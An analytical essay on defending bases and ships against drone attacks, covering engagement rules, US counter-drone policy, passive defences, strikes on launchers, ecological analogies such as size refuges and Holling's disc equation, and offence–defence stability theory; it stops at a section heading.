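American air defenders work under one of three orders. "Weapons free" allows them to shoot at any drone they have not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at drones they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a superior's command. A brigade can set a different order for each type of aircraft, for example free for quadcopters and tight for fixed-wing drones.

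Defenders can sometimes save ammunition by not firing at weapons that will miss. When the Houthis launched four ballistic missiles at the destroyer USS *Stockdale*, its crew shot down three and let the fourth go because it was off course. A land defender who can predict where a drone will come down can do the same.

Under "weapons tight", identifying a drone can take longer than its remaining flight. On 18 October 2023 two drones attacked the American garrison at al-Tanf in Syria. Standing procedure required the crew to identify each drone visually before shooting, and this took so long that the first one hit the base. The crew destroyed the second. One soldier told CNAS that if you wait to see a drone on camera, you will watch it all the way to the crash.

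The 10th Mountain soldiers then switched to procedural identification, which relies on where an aircraft is and how it flies. If something was flying towards the base at a Shahed's height and speed, where no American aircraft should be, they treated it as hostile. This saved time, but it depends on the enemy not knowing which routes friendly aircraft use. Militants had already worked out the Americans' landing corridors and programmed drones to fly along them.

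Defenders sometimes ignore real threats and sometimes fire on friendly aircraft. Before the fatal strike on Tower 22 in Jordan, the outpost's radar detected the drone, but the crew dismissed it as too far away, too slow, or possibly birds or trash. In the Red Sea, American forces shot down one of the navy's own F/A-18 fighters. Loosening the rules for opening fire makes missed threats rarer but friendly fire more common, so only better sensors can reduce both.

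Longer-range radar gives the crew more time to be sure of a target. Most of the bases' radars reached only four miles, about two minutes of flight for a Shahed-136, and the crews had even less time in practice. Al-Asad air base in Iraq had flat ground around it and a radar that reached 12 miles, or about six minutes of flight. The base stopped 39 drones in a row.

Clumsy software wastes part of this time. Crews had to go through as many as 14 menus and clicks before firing, and they watched several screens because their weapons did not share one. CNAS wants AI to help identify targets and assign weapons, arguing that handling targets one at a time will fail against larger attacks. The task force is more cautious. Its handbook limits AI to sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies, not deciding what to engage, although the task force expects to allow more autonomy in combat than at home.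 CNAS is probably right about speed, since no crew can go through 14 menus and clicks for each of 60 drones. But faster software also repeats a mistaken identification faster, and the corridor trick would fool a program that relied on the same rules.

### Civilian airspace

In populated areas, bullets and falling drones can hit civilians, and jamming can disrupt the navigation and radios of passing airliners. In the United States, rules meant to limit these dangers have delayed both weapons purchases and decisions to fire.

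The Pentagon has loosened its rules for defending domestic bases against drones in stages. Guidance from December 2025 replaced about ten older memos. According to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name), commanders may now act beyond the base fence and treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat. The department deliberately left out detailed criteria for when to engage and gave commanders 60 days to write local procedures.

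In a memo signed on 28 September 2026 and released on 2 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. The memo targets bottlenecks including radio-frequency permits and safety reviews, and aims to cut approval of tested software from months to days or weeks (Vincent, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, 2026). Hegseth issued a corrected copy on 5 November. Officials must record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF-401 (Vincent, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026). The corrections were minor and mostly changed which lawyers handle the reviews.

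These memos should get equipment to bases sooner, but they don't reduce the seconds that crews lose during an attack. They also push reviewers toward approval, because each refusal is now recorded against the reviewer who made it. The mistaken laser shot near El Paso in February 2026 shows why some reviews exist.

An agreement that five departments announced on 9 November provides some balance. Vincent (2026) reports in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, will assess proposed systems quickly and can close airspace if it thinks a system is unsafe. The departments have not published the text, so it is unclear whose decision prevails if the FAA and a base commander disagree.

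### Hiding, spreading out and taking cover

The army calls passive measures the first line of defence against air threats. They need no radar or decision to shoot, most never run out, and they also help against artillery and missiles. The manual lists five kinds: camouflage, deception, dispersal, movement and protective construction.

**Shelters.** Operation Spiderweb succeeded partly because Russia parked its bombers in the open. A solid roof would probably have stopped many of the quadcopters, whose charges were small. A shelter that cost $5 million (an assumed figure) and protected a $100 million aircraft would be worth building if it lowered the chance of losing the aircraft by five percentage points over its lifetime. CNAS warns that a hangar may still fail against a swarm, since later drones can fly through the hole the first one makes.

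The task force's September guide recommends dividing barracks and dining halls with walls that stop fragments. Iran aimed at such buildings in 2026. If 200 people eat in one hall, a single hit can reach all of them, but dividing it into four sections would cut that to about 50. Bunkers depend on detection, because soldiers need time to reach them.

Nets and cages can catch an FPV drone before it explodes, and both armies in Ukraine use them widely. They offer little protection against bombs dropped from above or charges on a timer. Armour adds weight, and Russian crews who covered their tanks in sheet metal lost mobility and were still vulnerable to drones with penetrating charges.

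**Decoys.** If an enemy can't tell 10 real launchers from 20 false ones, only a third of its drones go to real targets, so it needs three times as many for the same damage. Ukraine uses many wooden decoys, which have drawn some of Russia's expensive munitions. A decoy that also has to fool heat, radar and radio sensors costs more. The army advises making a decoy slightly easier to spot than the real thing, such as by covering a false command post with only part of a camouflage net.

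**Dispersal and movement.** Spreading out limits what one drone can destroy, and moving makes a target's last known position useless, but both slow an army down. Dispersal also gives air defences more sites to protect. The 10th Mountain brigade had so few Coyote interceptors that it moved them between its eight bases nearly every day, which worked because nobody was attacking the transport.

Interception rates don't measure the benefits of passive defence, which may be why it gets less attention than it deserves. They count a drone that hits a wooden decoy launcher as a failure of the defence, even though the decoy worked as intended.

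### Striking launchers and factories

The army's manual also says the best time to defeat a drone is while it is still on the ground. A strike on a store of 100 Shaheds can destroy them all at once, and defenders don't have to identify each drone in the last two minutes before impact.

The Red Sea campaign shows how hard it is to destroy drones and missiles before they are launched. American and British forces began striking Houthi weapons in Yemen in January 2024, yet attempted attacks on ships rose to a peak of 50 that June before falling sharply. The heavier American campaign of March to May 2025 struck more than 1,000 targets. Within a month, the American command for the region reported 69 per cent fewer ballistic missile launches and 55 per cent fewer drone strikes, and a ceasefire followed in May. Drone strikes probably fell less because drones are easier to hide and need only a truck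 or a rail to launch. Houthi air defences shot down at least a dozen American Reaper surveillance drones. The Houthis kept or rebuilt enough weapons to join the war of 2026.

Iran's attacks in 2026 declined faster, and the task force partly credits counter-drone equipment and training that arrived quickly from Ukraine. These could have reduced the share of drones that hit, but they don't easily explain why Iran launched so many fewer. The bombing of its launchers is a better explanation, though Iran may also have been saving drones for later, and it had reportedly rebuilt its stocks by November.

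Any effect that Ukraine's strikes on Russian component factories had in 2025 was temporary, since launches later rose again.

A raid on a factory that stopped production of 100 Shaheds a day for two months would deprive the attacker of 6,000 drones, worth $210 million. It would save the defender $30 million if the alternative was interceptor drones at $5,000 a kill, but $3 billion if the alternative was missiles at $500,000 a kill. Striking factories is therefore most valuable to the defender with the most expensive defence. It is also dangerous in a crisis, because each side gains by destroying the other's launchers first.

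### American spending and a war over Taiwan

A 2025 CNAS study by Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell examines whether the Pentagon has bought what its doctrine requires. Spending jumped after Islamic State launched more than 120 drone attacks in two days around Mosul, Iraq, in October 2016, and by 2018 the Pentagon was spending over $11 billion a year on weapons that could be used against drones. Spending rose again, by less, after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

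These totals overstate the Pentagon's spending on drone defence because CNAS counts every air-defence system that might be relevant. In 2018 they included $2 billion for Patriot systems and $1.3 billion for SM-3s, which can't hit drones. The army spent far less on defences against small drones: $302 million in 2019, about $70 million over the next two years, and $760 million in 2022. It then cut its orders of Coyotes to 172 in 2022 and 203 in 2023, although the Coyote was the most effective weapon on the bases in the Middle East. CNAS also says that spending more than doubled between 2015 and 2025, but its figures of $4.8 billion for procurement and $7.4 billion planned show a rise of about half.

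A CNAS study warns that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan if massed Chinese drones overwhelm its scattered forces. In 2024, China ordered a million one-way attack drones for delivery by 2026. To see what such drones might do, CNAS ran a tabletop exercise set 42 days into a war, when both sides had used up their best missiles. Three teams planned American defences against six scripted attacks.

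Marines on Yonaguni, a Japanese island of less than 11 square miles, had ample defences against two of the three attacks because positions on a small island can protect one another. The other attack was a swarm of about 220 FPV drones launched from boats. On Mindanao in the Philippines, the air bases were about 100 miles apart and there were not enough defences to cover them all, even though no attack involved more than 35 drones.

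The exercise is good evidence about geography and supply. Whatever the hit rates, a weapon that reaches a few miles can't protect a base 100 miles away, and interceptors would have to cross contested sea. It is weak evidence about who would win, because CNAS wrote the Chinese attacks, estimated the ranges of some weapons, and gave the Americans lasers and microwave weapons they had not yet fielded at scale. It also left out the attacks American forces would be making on Chinese launchers.

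### Have drones changed war that much?

In CNAS's 2024 study *Evolution Not Revolution*, Pettyjohn argued that drones had improved existing ways of fighting in Ukraine without overturning them. The army's 2023 manual similarly describes the actions that soldiers take against drones as "not very different" from those against a helicopter. Hegseth, by contrast, calls small drones "the defining threat of our time".

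Evidence from attacks at sea and on American bases supports the sceptics. Only 18 per cent of Houthi attacks caused damage, mostly to commercial ships. Shaheds made up 66 per cent of Iran's counterattack in the first ten days of the 2026 war, according to the task force, but did not erode American combat power. Wealthy forces with aircraft, radar and time to shelter their people can absorb attacks on this scale, though at great expense.

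The best evidence against the sceptical view comes from the front line in Ukraine. The task force cites accounts in which FPV drones caused 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged or destroyed equipment and 70 to 80 per cent of its casualties, although only 20 to 40 per cent of the drones hit their targets. Such figures come from units in combat, which may exaggerate them, but even if the true shares were half as large, the FPV drone would be one of the most important weapons of the war. The sceptical view therefore seems right so far about air bases and warships, but it seems to understate the threat to infantry. Shelters, dispersal and cheap guns are also useful against older weapons, so the case for them depends little on which view is right.

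### Tested in war and tested in exercises

| Part of doctrine | Where forces have tried it | Largest test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soldiers defending a base | Iraq, Syria and Jordan | Five Shaheds, 15 minutes apart |
| Cheap weapons first, missiles last | Ukraine | Hundreds of drones a night |
| Fighter aircraft as the outer layer | Red Sea, Israel, the Gulf | About 1,000 drones in 12 days |
| Nets, decoys, dispersal | Ukraine | Daily use along the front |
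| Strikes on launchers | Yemen, Iran | More than 1,000 targets in Yemen |
| Microwaves as the last layer | Exercises and a company's demonstration | 49 drones with one pulse |
| Defence against a true swarm | Exercises and a tabletop game | About 220 drones, on paper |

Defence against the largest attacks depends on the parts of the doctrine that forces have tested only in exercises. Exercises do reveal some weaknesses. In October 2025, a joint exercise at Eglin air base in Florida sent drones with several kinds of control, including optical fibre, against layered defences. The jammers had a short range, and the drones were hard to catch with nets and hard for soldiers with rifles to hit at night.

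But exercises can also hide weaknesses. The prototypes that the 10th Mountain brigade received had easily beaten imitation enemy drones in the United States, but all of them failed against real Iranian drones. The brigade's successful interceptions all came from established weapons. The common standards at Falcon Peak make comparisons between systems fairer, but they cannot show how a system would do against an enemy who has studied it.

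## Size refuges in ecology and how far they apply to weapons

Doctrine calls for commanders to shelter or spread out whatever they can't do without, but a destroyer or an air base is hard to hide. Ecologists have long studied a similar problem, because many animals live among smaller predators that outnumber them. Some prey reach a size refuge, the size at which their predators can no longer eat them. Other prey survive because so many appear at once that predators can't eat them all, an effect called predator satiation.

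Both ideas seem to fit drone warfare, but the drones' role differs. When drones attack a ship, they are the predators, like starfish around a large mussel. When a salvo of drones flies into air defences, the defences are the predators and the drones are the prey, like a cloud of insects flying past hungry birds.

### Prey that outgrow their predators

The best-known test of a size refuge comes from the Pacific coast of North America, where the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* eats the California mussel. Paine (1976), in *Size‐Limited Predation*, kept starfish off one area by hand for five years. The mussels there grew to more than 8 to 10 centimetres, and when he let the starfish return, those weighing 203 grams could not eat them. He also built clumps of mussels of known sizes, protected them with plastic screens until they had attached themselves, then exposed them to starfish. Significantly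 more of the mussels he expected to be too large to eat survived.

The mussels in the cleared area reached a safe size only because somebody kept predators away while they grew. Even then, they were safe only from starfish up to a certain size. The average starfish weighed about 150 grams in some places and several times as much in others. In five experiments, Paine moved starfish between places, and they grew to a size that suited local conditions. A mussel that is large enough to be safe on one shore may therefore be eaten on another.

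On land, the clearest evidence comes from the Serengeti, a savannah in Tanzania and Kenya where ten species of large carnivore hunt 28 species of hoofed animal. Ecologists there used 40 years of records to work out what share of adult deaths predators caused. Predators caused all adult deaths among oribi and impala, which are both antelopes, 23 per cent among buffalo, about 5 per cent among giraffes, and none among the very largest animals. Above a body weight of about 150 kilograms, the share drops quickly and food rather than predators limits the population.

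Between 1980 and 1987, poaching and poisoning removed most of the lions, hyenas and jackals from the northern Serengeti, while the neighbouring Mara Reserve in Kenya kept its predators. This allowed a further test. Five species lighter than or near the threshold became much more common in the northern Serengeti, then declined when the predators returned. Giraffes did not increase. The comparison is imperfect because oribi don't live in the Mara, and warthog and topi declined there for other reasons, but it is much stronger evidence than the death records alone.

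The 150-kilogram threshold doesn't hold everywhere. In *Predator–prey size relationships in an African large-mammal food web*, Owen-Smith and Mills used 46 years of carcass records for 22 prey species in South Africa's Kruger National Park, corrected for the small carcasses that rangers tend to miss. Predators caused almost all deaths among species up to the size of a giraffe (800 to 1,200 kilograms in the paper), and only animals well over 1,000 kilograms were nearly safe. Part of the gap between the two parks may come from the method, since carcass records count a starving buffalo that lions finish off as a kill. But that alone can hardly explain why predators cause 5 per cent of giraffe deaths in one park and nearly 100 per cent in the other. How large an animal has to be to be safe depends on which predators live around it and how hungry they are.

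Growing large also takes food and time. *Food web effects of prey size refugia* (Chase, 1999) mathematically models prey that are vulnerable when young and safe as adults. As the environment becomes more productive, more of the young survive to a safe size and predators have less effect. When the models include a smaller competitor that eats the same food but never reaches a safe size, the small species wins where food is scarce, and the large one wins where food is plentiful because predators eat its competitor.

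In between, either species can win, depending on which was common at the start. Ecologists call these outcomes alternative stable states because either can persist in the same surroundings once it is established. Chase thinks they may explain many natural situations, but the models show only that they are possible.

### Escaping by staying small

Prey can also escape by being small, though this usually depends on their habitat too. Whitefish in Scandinavian lakes often come in two forms, dwarfs that live in open water and giants that feed near the bottom. Öhlund, Bodin and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological speciation in European whitefish is driven by a large‐gaped predator*, collected data on 358 lakes, mostly by interviewing local fishers, and found both forms in 153 of them. They tested 13 possible explanations, including the lake's altitude, its temperature and the other fish in it. The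 two forms developed in lakes that had northern pike and were large and deep enough, and this rule correctly classified 90 per cent of the lakes.

People had stocked many of the lakes with whitefish on known dates, so Öhlund and colleagues could follow how the split develops. In lakes with pike, much of the size difference appeared within a few decades, but genetic differences took longer. Smaller or shallower lakes with pike had either dwarfs or giants, but not both.

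Pike have large mouths and mostly stay in the shallows. A young whitefish can eat the large invertebrates there and try to outgrow the pike, or it can stay in open water, where food is poorer but there are few pike. In one run of a computer model, the pike could eat fish up to 18 centimetres long. Giant whitefish put off breeding until they reached 18.2 centimetres, just too big for the pike to eat, while dwarfs bred at 9.7 centimetres. Pike could easily swallow the dwarfs, which were safe because they lived in open water. Trout, charr and perch have smaller mouths and did not cause whitefish to split into giants and dwarfs, because whitefish can outgrow these predators without leaving open water.

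Being small can also help an animal dodge. *Effect of inertia on the evasion and pursuit dynamics of prey swarms* (Chakraborty, Laha and De, 2022) simulates one predator chasing a group of prey. A predator with a tenth of the prey's mass, in the model's scaled units, caught the whole group. One with 100 times the prey's mass turned so slowly that the prey doubled back past it and escaped.

But small animals generally have more enemies. Lions in the Serengeti are worse at catching gazelles than at catching wildebeest, but they and most other carnivores still take gazelles when they can. Only lions threaten buffalo and giraffes, while ecologists found that leopards, hyenas, lions, jackals, baboons, eagles and pythons all killed oribi, a small antelope.

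### How many prey a predator can take

Even a predator that can catch its prey can kill only a limited number in a day. The ecologist C. S. Holling demonstrated this by having a blindfolded assistant pick up sandpaper discs from a table. With more discs on the table, the assistant found each one sooner but took just as long to pick it up and put it aside.

Holling (1959), in *Some Characteristics of Simple Types of Predation and Parasitism*, turned this into an equation, which Deng, in *Lecture Notes on Predation Functional Forms*, derives in a few lines. Let *N* be the density of prey, *a* the attack rate (roughly, the area that a predator searches in an hour) and *h* the handling time, which is how long each catch keeps the predator from looking for the next. If a predator hunts for *T* hours and catches *X* prey, it has *T* − *hX* hours left for searching, so

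*X* = *a* × *N* × (*T* − *hX*)

Solving for *X* and dividing by *T* gives the number of prey caught per hour:

*X* / *T* = *aN* / (1 + *ahN*)

When prey are scarce, *ahN* is tiny and the predator catches about *aN* an hour, so doubling the prey roughly doubles the catch. When prey are very common, *ahN* is much larger than 1, the *aN* in the numerator and denominator cancel, and the catch levels off at 1/*h*. Suppose a predator searches one hectare an hour (*a* = 1) and needs six minutes for each catch (*h* = 0.1 hours).

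| Prey per hectare | Caught per hour | Catch as a share of the prey on one hectare |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |

The catch never exceeds ten an hour, however dense the prey. The risk to each animal therefore keeps falling as the group grows. Lundberg (2012) calls this safety in numbers in *The disc equation*, and adds that it tends to destabilise the two populations, because predators have the least effect on prey when prey are most abundant.

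Some predators get better at finding prey as they meet more of it. *A derivation of Holling's type I, II and III functional responses* (Dawes and Souza, 2013) describes the usual way to model this, which is to let the attack rate rise with prey density. The curve of prey eaten against density then rises slowly at first, steepens and levels off at the same 1/*h*. Rare prey benefit because the predator has had little practice. Lack of practice may also have helped the drone at Tower 22 in Jordan, which the crew saw on radar and dismissed.

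The equation can greatly overestimate how many prey a predator takes in the wild. NIMBioS's *Type II Functional Response* describes an experiment in which Wiedenmann and O'Neil gave a predatory stinkbug different numbers of beetle larvae. They estimated a handling time of 0.9 hours, so a bug should take at most about 15.5 larvae in 14 hours of daylight. In the field it took about two a day, even when larvae were abundant. The curve had fitted the laboratory data well, so a good fit under controlled conditions is weak evidence about the limit outside them. Similarly, some counter-drone weapons beat imitation drones on American test ranges and then failed against real ones.

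### Air defence as a predator

The engagement limit of an air defence is the same as Holling's limit. In the saturation example, the handling time is the 15 seconds that a channel spends on each target, which limits the channel to 12 engagements in the time available, however many drones attack.

| In Holling's equation | For a predator | For an air defence |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Prey per hectare | Drones in range |
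| *a* | How fast it finds prey | How fast radar and crews find and identify targets |
| *h* | Time to chase, kill and eat one animal | Time to aim, fire and check the result |
| *T* | Hours of hunting | Time the drones stay in range |
| 1/*h* | Most prey per hour | Most engagements per channel per hour |

This explains why better sensors don't always help. A radar that identifies drones faster raises *a*, which helps a lot against a few drones but hardly at all against hundreds. A radar that detects them from further away can raise *T*, if the weapons have the range to use the extra time, and that helps against any number of drones. A shorter engagement or another channel also helps against any number. Li, Brose and colleagues (2017), in *How patch size and refuge availability change interaction strength and population dynamics*, simulated a predator hunting prey that could hide in up to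 75 per cent of the area. With hiding places, prey had to be more common before the predator came near its maximum catch. The maximum itself stayed the same, but Li and colleagues had assumed it was fixed, so the simulation doesn't test this. The assumption seems reasonable for an air defence, since a drone hiding behind hills doesn't change how long a gun needs for the next one.

The predators in Holling's equation run out of time but never get full, so UBC's *Functional Responses, Holling's Disk Equation, and Predation Modeling Outline* distinguishes saturation in the equation from satiation. Real predators can be limited by either, and many probably stop eating because they need to digest. For an air defence battery, the equivalent of satiation is an empty magazine, and adding channels would only empty its launchers sooner.

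### Cicadas and massed attacks

Periodical cicadas in the eastern United States are the textbook example of predator satiation. They spend 13 or 17 years underground, and then a whole generation emerges within a few weeks. Suppose the birds and other predators in one wood can eat at most 100,000 cicadas in that time. If 100,000 emerge, few may survive to breed, but if a million emerge, at least 900,000 escape.

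A massed drone attack works the same way, and its timing matters as much as the number of drones. Cicadas that emerge early or late face hungry predators when few other cicadas are out. Similarly, if drones arrive a few at a time over an hour, each gun has time to shoot them down.

The long gap between generations also protects cicadas. A bird population that grew because of one emergence would shrink again long before the next, so predators can't build up their numbers to match. Russia has instead launched thousands of drones every month, which gave Ukraine both the reason and the practice to expand its defences and its output of interceptor drones. An attacker who saved up drones for years and launched them in the first days of a war would resemble the cicadas much more closely. China's order of a million one-way attack drones could be used this way, though stored drones age, and the defender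 may learn of the stockpile and prepare.

*The Future of Military Robotics Looks Like a Nature Documentary* (Allen, 2017) compares drones to flocks of birds and treats animals as proof of what machines could one day do. A pigeon manoeuvres better in flight than any drone of the time and navigates and avoids collisions better than any self-driving car, with a brain, eyes and ears that need less than one watt. Allen describes a flock of snow geese 12 miles long and asks how an aircraft carrier and its escorts would cope with millions of explosive drones that could fly as far as geese. Engineers could also give a robot bird things that no animal has, such as radar and explosives.

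The security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the essay in a blog post, *Military Robots as a Nature Analog* (2017). One reader suggested that sailors could shoot the drones with shotguns, as hunters in the Midwest shoot geese. Another replied that a hunter is happy with one bird, while hitting 99 per cent of the drones might not be enough to protect a carrier.

The biggest difference between a predator and an air defence is that the defence succeeds only if it stops almost everything. Predator satiation does a bird no harm, because the bird has succeeded once it has eaten its fill, however many cicadas it missed. Drones that get past a defence can destroy it, and if a carrier group stops 99 per cent of 1,000 drones, ten still get through.

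A third reader asked what the drones would cost and where anyone would keep them before launch. Allen mentioned commercial drones at under $500, though he said they lacked range and payload. A million of those would cost $500 million, far less than an aircraft carrier. A drone that can carry a useful charge hundreds of miles costs about as much as a Shahed, or $35 billion for a million. Geese can number in the millions without anyone paying for them because they feed and breed themselves. Still, an attacker doesn't need millions of drones to saturate the defences of a single group of ships.

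### How large prey lose their refuge

Paine defined the refuge as a size at which no single predator can eat the prey. He noted that such prey can still succumb to concentrated attacks by many small enemies, such as aphids, fungi and internal parasites.

Wolves kill moose and bison, which are faster than wolves and several times heavier. The technology writer David Hambling proposed wolf packs as a model for drones in his book *Swarm Troopers*, and Isegoria's *This zig-zagging slows it down* (2024) reprints the passage. In simulations, two rules are enough for a pack to spread out and surround its prey. Each wolf runs towards the prey until it is a certain distance away, then moves away from any other wolf at the same distance from the prey. The prey keeps turning away from the nearest wolf, and its zigzag path lets another wolf catch up by running in a straight line.

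Wolves can follow both rules without a leader or a plan, as long as each knows where the prey and the other wolves are. This makes the pack a true swarm in the sense used for drones. Its behaviour is also easy to copy, although a drone that can't detect its neighbours would need a radio link, which an enemy can jam.

Hambling's other example is the Harris hawk, which hunts in family groups of four to six. Often several hawks dive at a rabbit from different directions, and the rabbit dodges one or two before another catches it. The hawks can also attack in relays, each chasing the prey a short way before the next takes over. Researchers counted up to 20 swoops in one chase over half a mile before the animal gave out. Iran's five days of attacks on an American base in Jordan wore down the defenders' Patriots in a similar way.

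Lions often hunt together too. In Kruger National Park, Owen-Smith and Mills found that animals more than twice a lion's weight made up a substantial part of lions' food, although lions killed only a small share of those animals. Killer whales hunting in groups can kill whales much larger than themselves. Size is therefore only a partial refuge for many large animals, and how much it protects them depends on how well their predators cooperate.

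Parasites can weaken a large animal for years without needing to kill it. Ukraine's strikes on Russian oil refineries are a rough equivalent, since no single drone destroys a refinery, but repeated damage keeps parts of it shut. Defenders tend to count targets destroyed, so they can easily underestimate this kind of loss.

### Does size protect ships and tanks?

Allen used animals to show what small machines could become, and Hambling used them to show how they could cooperate. Whether a large weapon can be too large for its attackers to destroy is a separate question. The answer below is inferred from ecology and is not an established theory of war.

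Larger ships can carry better defences. Doubling a ship's length, width and height quadruples its surface area and multiplies its volume by eight, so armour of the same thickness makes up half as large a share of its weight. The ship can also carry about eight times as many interceptors and a much larger power plant. A 100-kilowatt laser needs about 330 kilowatts of electricity while it fires, which is far easier to supply on a warship than on a truck.

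However, the large ship probably costs about eight times as much, and eight small ships could carry the same number of interceptors between them. The large ship is harder to saturate because its interceptors are all in one place, but a single hit can't sink all eight small ships. Hughes's salvo equation describes this tradeoff, and Hughes favored more ships.

Attack drones also differ from predators in ways that mostly favour the drones. Mussels are safe from small starfish because the starfish can't open them, but a drone carries explosives and doesn't need to open or swallow its target. Some parts of a ship or an air base can't be armoured, however large the whole is. A radar antenna has to let radio waves through, and losing its radar can take a destroyer out of the fight without sinking it.

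Predators also avoid getting hurt. Ortiz, Ramos-Jiliberto and Arim (2023), in *Prey selection along a predators' body size gradient*, examined the stomachs of 619 killifish from ponds in Uruguay. Small fish ate small prey, as expected from their mouth size. The largest could have eaten almost anything, but they avoided large carnivorous prey, probably because of the danger. Large animals are safe partly because they can injure whatever attacks them. This ability gives little protection against a drone, which its owner expects to lose anyway, but it may still deter the people who launch the drone.

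Prey that outgrow their predators can reduce the predators' numbers by depriving them of food. In *Predatory Potential of Chrysoperla carnea and Cryptolaemus montrouzieri Larvae*, a laboratory study of a cotton pest, Khan, Sayyed and colleagues (2012) fed mealybugs of different ages to lacewing and ladybird larvae. One stage of ladybird larva ate an average of 439 of the youngest mealybugs. Both predators caught fewer of the older, larger mealybugs, took longer to develop on them and later laid fewer eggs. A drone factory keeps building as long as somebody pays, regardless of what its drones hit, so a ship's survival doesn't by itself reduce the next attack.

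The attacker can also change much faster than the target. Paine's mussels needed up to five years to outgrow starfish of one size, and larger starfish could still eat them. A navy needs years to build a destroyer and then keeps it for decades, whereas Russia went from the Geran-3 to the larger Geran-5 in about a year. A ship that can withstand this year's drones may not withstand those of the next few years.

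A destroyer costs about $2 billion, enough to buy 57,000 Shaheds. If the ship stopped 99 per cent of them, about 570 would still hit it. Nobody could launch so many at one moving ship, and a warship, unlike a mussel, can sail out of range or call on aircraft. But the calculation shows that size alone can't protect a ship against an enemy willing to spend as much on attacking it as the ship cost, so the ship also needs the attacker to be poorer, further away or unable to find it.

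The record at sea fits this. American destroyers came through the Red Sea campaign without a hit, but the Houthi attacks were modest in size and fighter aircraft helped defend the ships. In the Black Sea, Ukraine's packs of sea drones repeatedly hit large Russian ships, much as wolves bring down a moose. The two cases also differ in many other ways, including the skill of the crews and how close the ships were to the enemy's coast, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the size of the attacks.

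The most useful thing the size refuge suggests about weapons is probably that size forces an attacker to spend more, even when it isn't a refuge. An FPV drone seldom destroys even a tank, and it would do little to a warship's hull. To threaten the hull, the attacker needs something like a sea drone, which costs far more. Each increase in toughness rules out the cheapest weapons, leaving fewer, more expensive attackers that are easier to stop and cost less to stop relative to their price.

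In Chase's models, only a rich environment lets many prey reach a safe size. This suggests that only a rich country can build many large, well-protected ships, and that a poorer one may do better with many small, cheap vessels, as Ukraine did. In moderately rich environments, the outcome in the models also depends on the starting point, and navies tend to keep building the kinds of ships they already have. But navies, unlike prey, can decide to change, so habit and shipyard jobs explain this at least as well as the models do.

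The whitefish example might suggest that medium-sized vehicles and ships are the most vulnerable, because they are too small to survive a hit and too large to hide. That is plausible for armoured vehicles in Ukraine, where drones have destroyed a great many. But the dwarf whitefish shows that being small isn't enough to protect a target. A single soldier is about the smallest target on a battlefield, and FPV pilots hunt soldiers constantly because a drone costing a few hundred dollars is cheap enough to use against one person.

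Living where pike rarely go protects the dwarfs. Troops can do something similar by staying underground or beyond the drones' range. But engineers can increase a weapon's range, and Russia's relay drones have already extended the reach of other drones so far that a depot once safely behind the front may now be within range.

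## What an unfavourable exchange ratio does to stability

When a country can't afford to stop its neighbour's drones, both governments usually know it, and that can change what they build in peacetime and whether one of them attacks in a crisis. Political scientists worked out most of the relevant theory for forts, tanks and nuclear missiles, long before cheap drones existed.

### The offence–defence balance

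The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the idea its classic form in 1978. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains that he saw two parts to it: how much a state gets for its money when it spends on attack rather than defence, and how much it gains by moving first.

The relative cost of attack and defence mainly affects arms-race stability, meaning that neither side gains by building more. Suppose one state adds $100 million of attacking forces, its rival needs half as much to restore the balance, and the first state then responds in the same proportion. The additions are $100 million, $50 million, $25 million and so on, and the race stops at a total of about $200 million. If each response must instead cost twice as much as the one before, the additions are $100 million,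 $200 million, $400 million and so on, and the race continues until one side can't afford the next response or decides to stop.

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. In 1914 the armies of continental Europe expected a short war and thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. That belief pushed every government to hurry, but it was wrong because trenches and machine guns gave the defender a large advantage.

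Garfinkel and Dafoe follow the definition in Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), which considers only cost and treats the advantage of striking first separately. The balance is the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

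The cost-exchange ratio doesn't measure who ends up holding the ground. A drone can be very expensive to stop and still be useless for capturing a town. A bad exchange ratio for the defender therefore doesn't by itself make conquest easy, and much of the disagreement about drones and stability comes from confusing the two.

### Exposed cities and protected missiles

During the Cold War, many strategists thought an exchange ratio that was unfavourable to the defender helped stability. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by attacking first, even though neither can protect its people.

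Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack can destroy 900 of the other's. The remaining 100 are still enough to wreck the attacker's cities. Now give the attacker a defence that can stop 95 warheads. It would do little against a full attack of 1,000, since 905 would get through, but it would let through only five of the 100 warheads that survived the attacker's own surprise attack. A modest defence of cities is therefore most useful to the side that strikes first, and both sides would know this in a crisis.

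This was the reasoning behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to two defensive sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. One site could protect the capital and the other a field of missiles. Arms controllers worried much less about defending missiles than about defending cities, because defending missiles protected the ability to retaliate. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

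The cost ratio supported the same conclusion. If a warhead costs less than the means of stopping it, a state that fears losing its second strike can build more warheads. Both sides then spend more, and their cities are as exposed as before. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee argued that this still holds, because it "will always be cheaper to build more offensive systems" (transcript on openparliament.ca). "Always" is too strong for weapons in general, as Ukraine's interceptor drones show, but the claim has held so far for long-range nuclear missiles.

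Exposed cities helped to keep the peace only as long as the retaliatory weapons were hard to destroy. Missiles sat in hardened silos and submarines hid in the ocean. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) call the survival of submarines central to strategic stability. They worry that AI could make progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that submarines could be found decades before the navy planned to replace them.

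### Nitze's test

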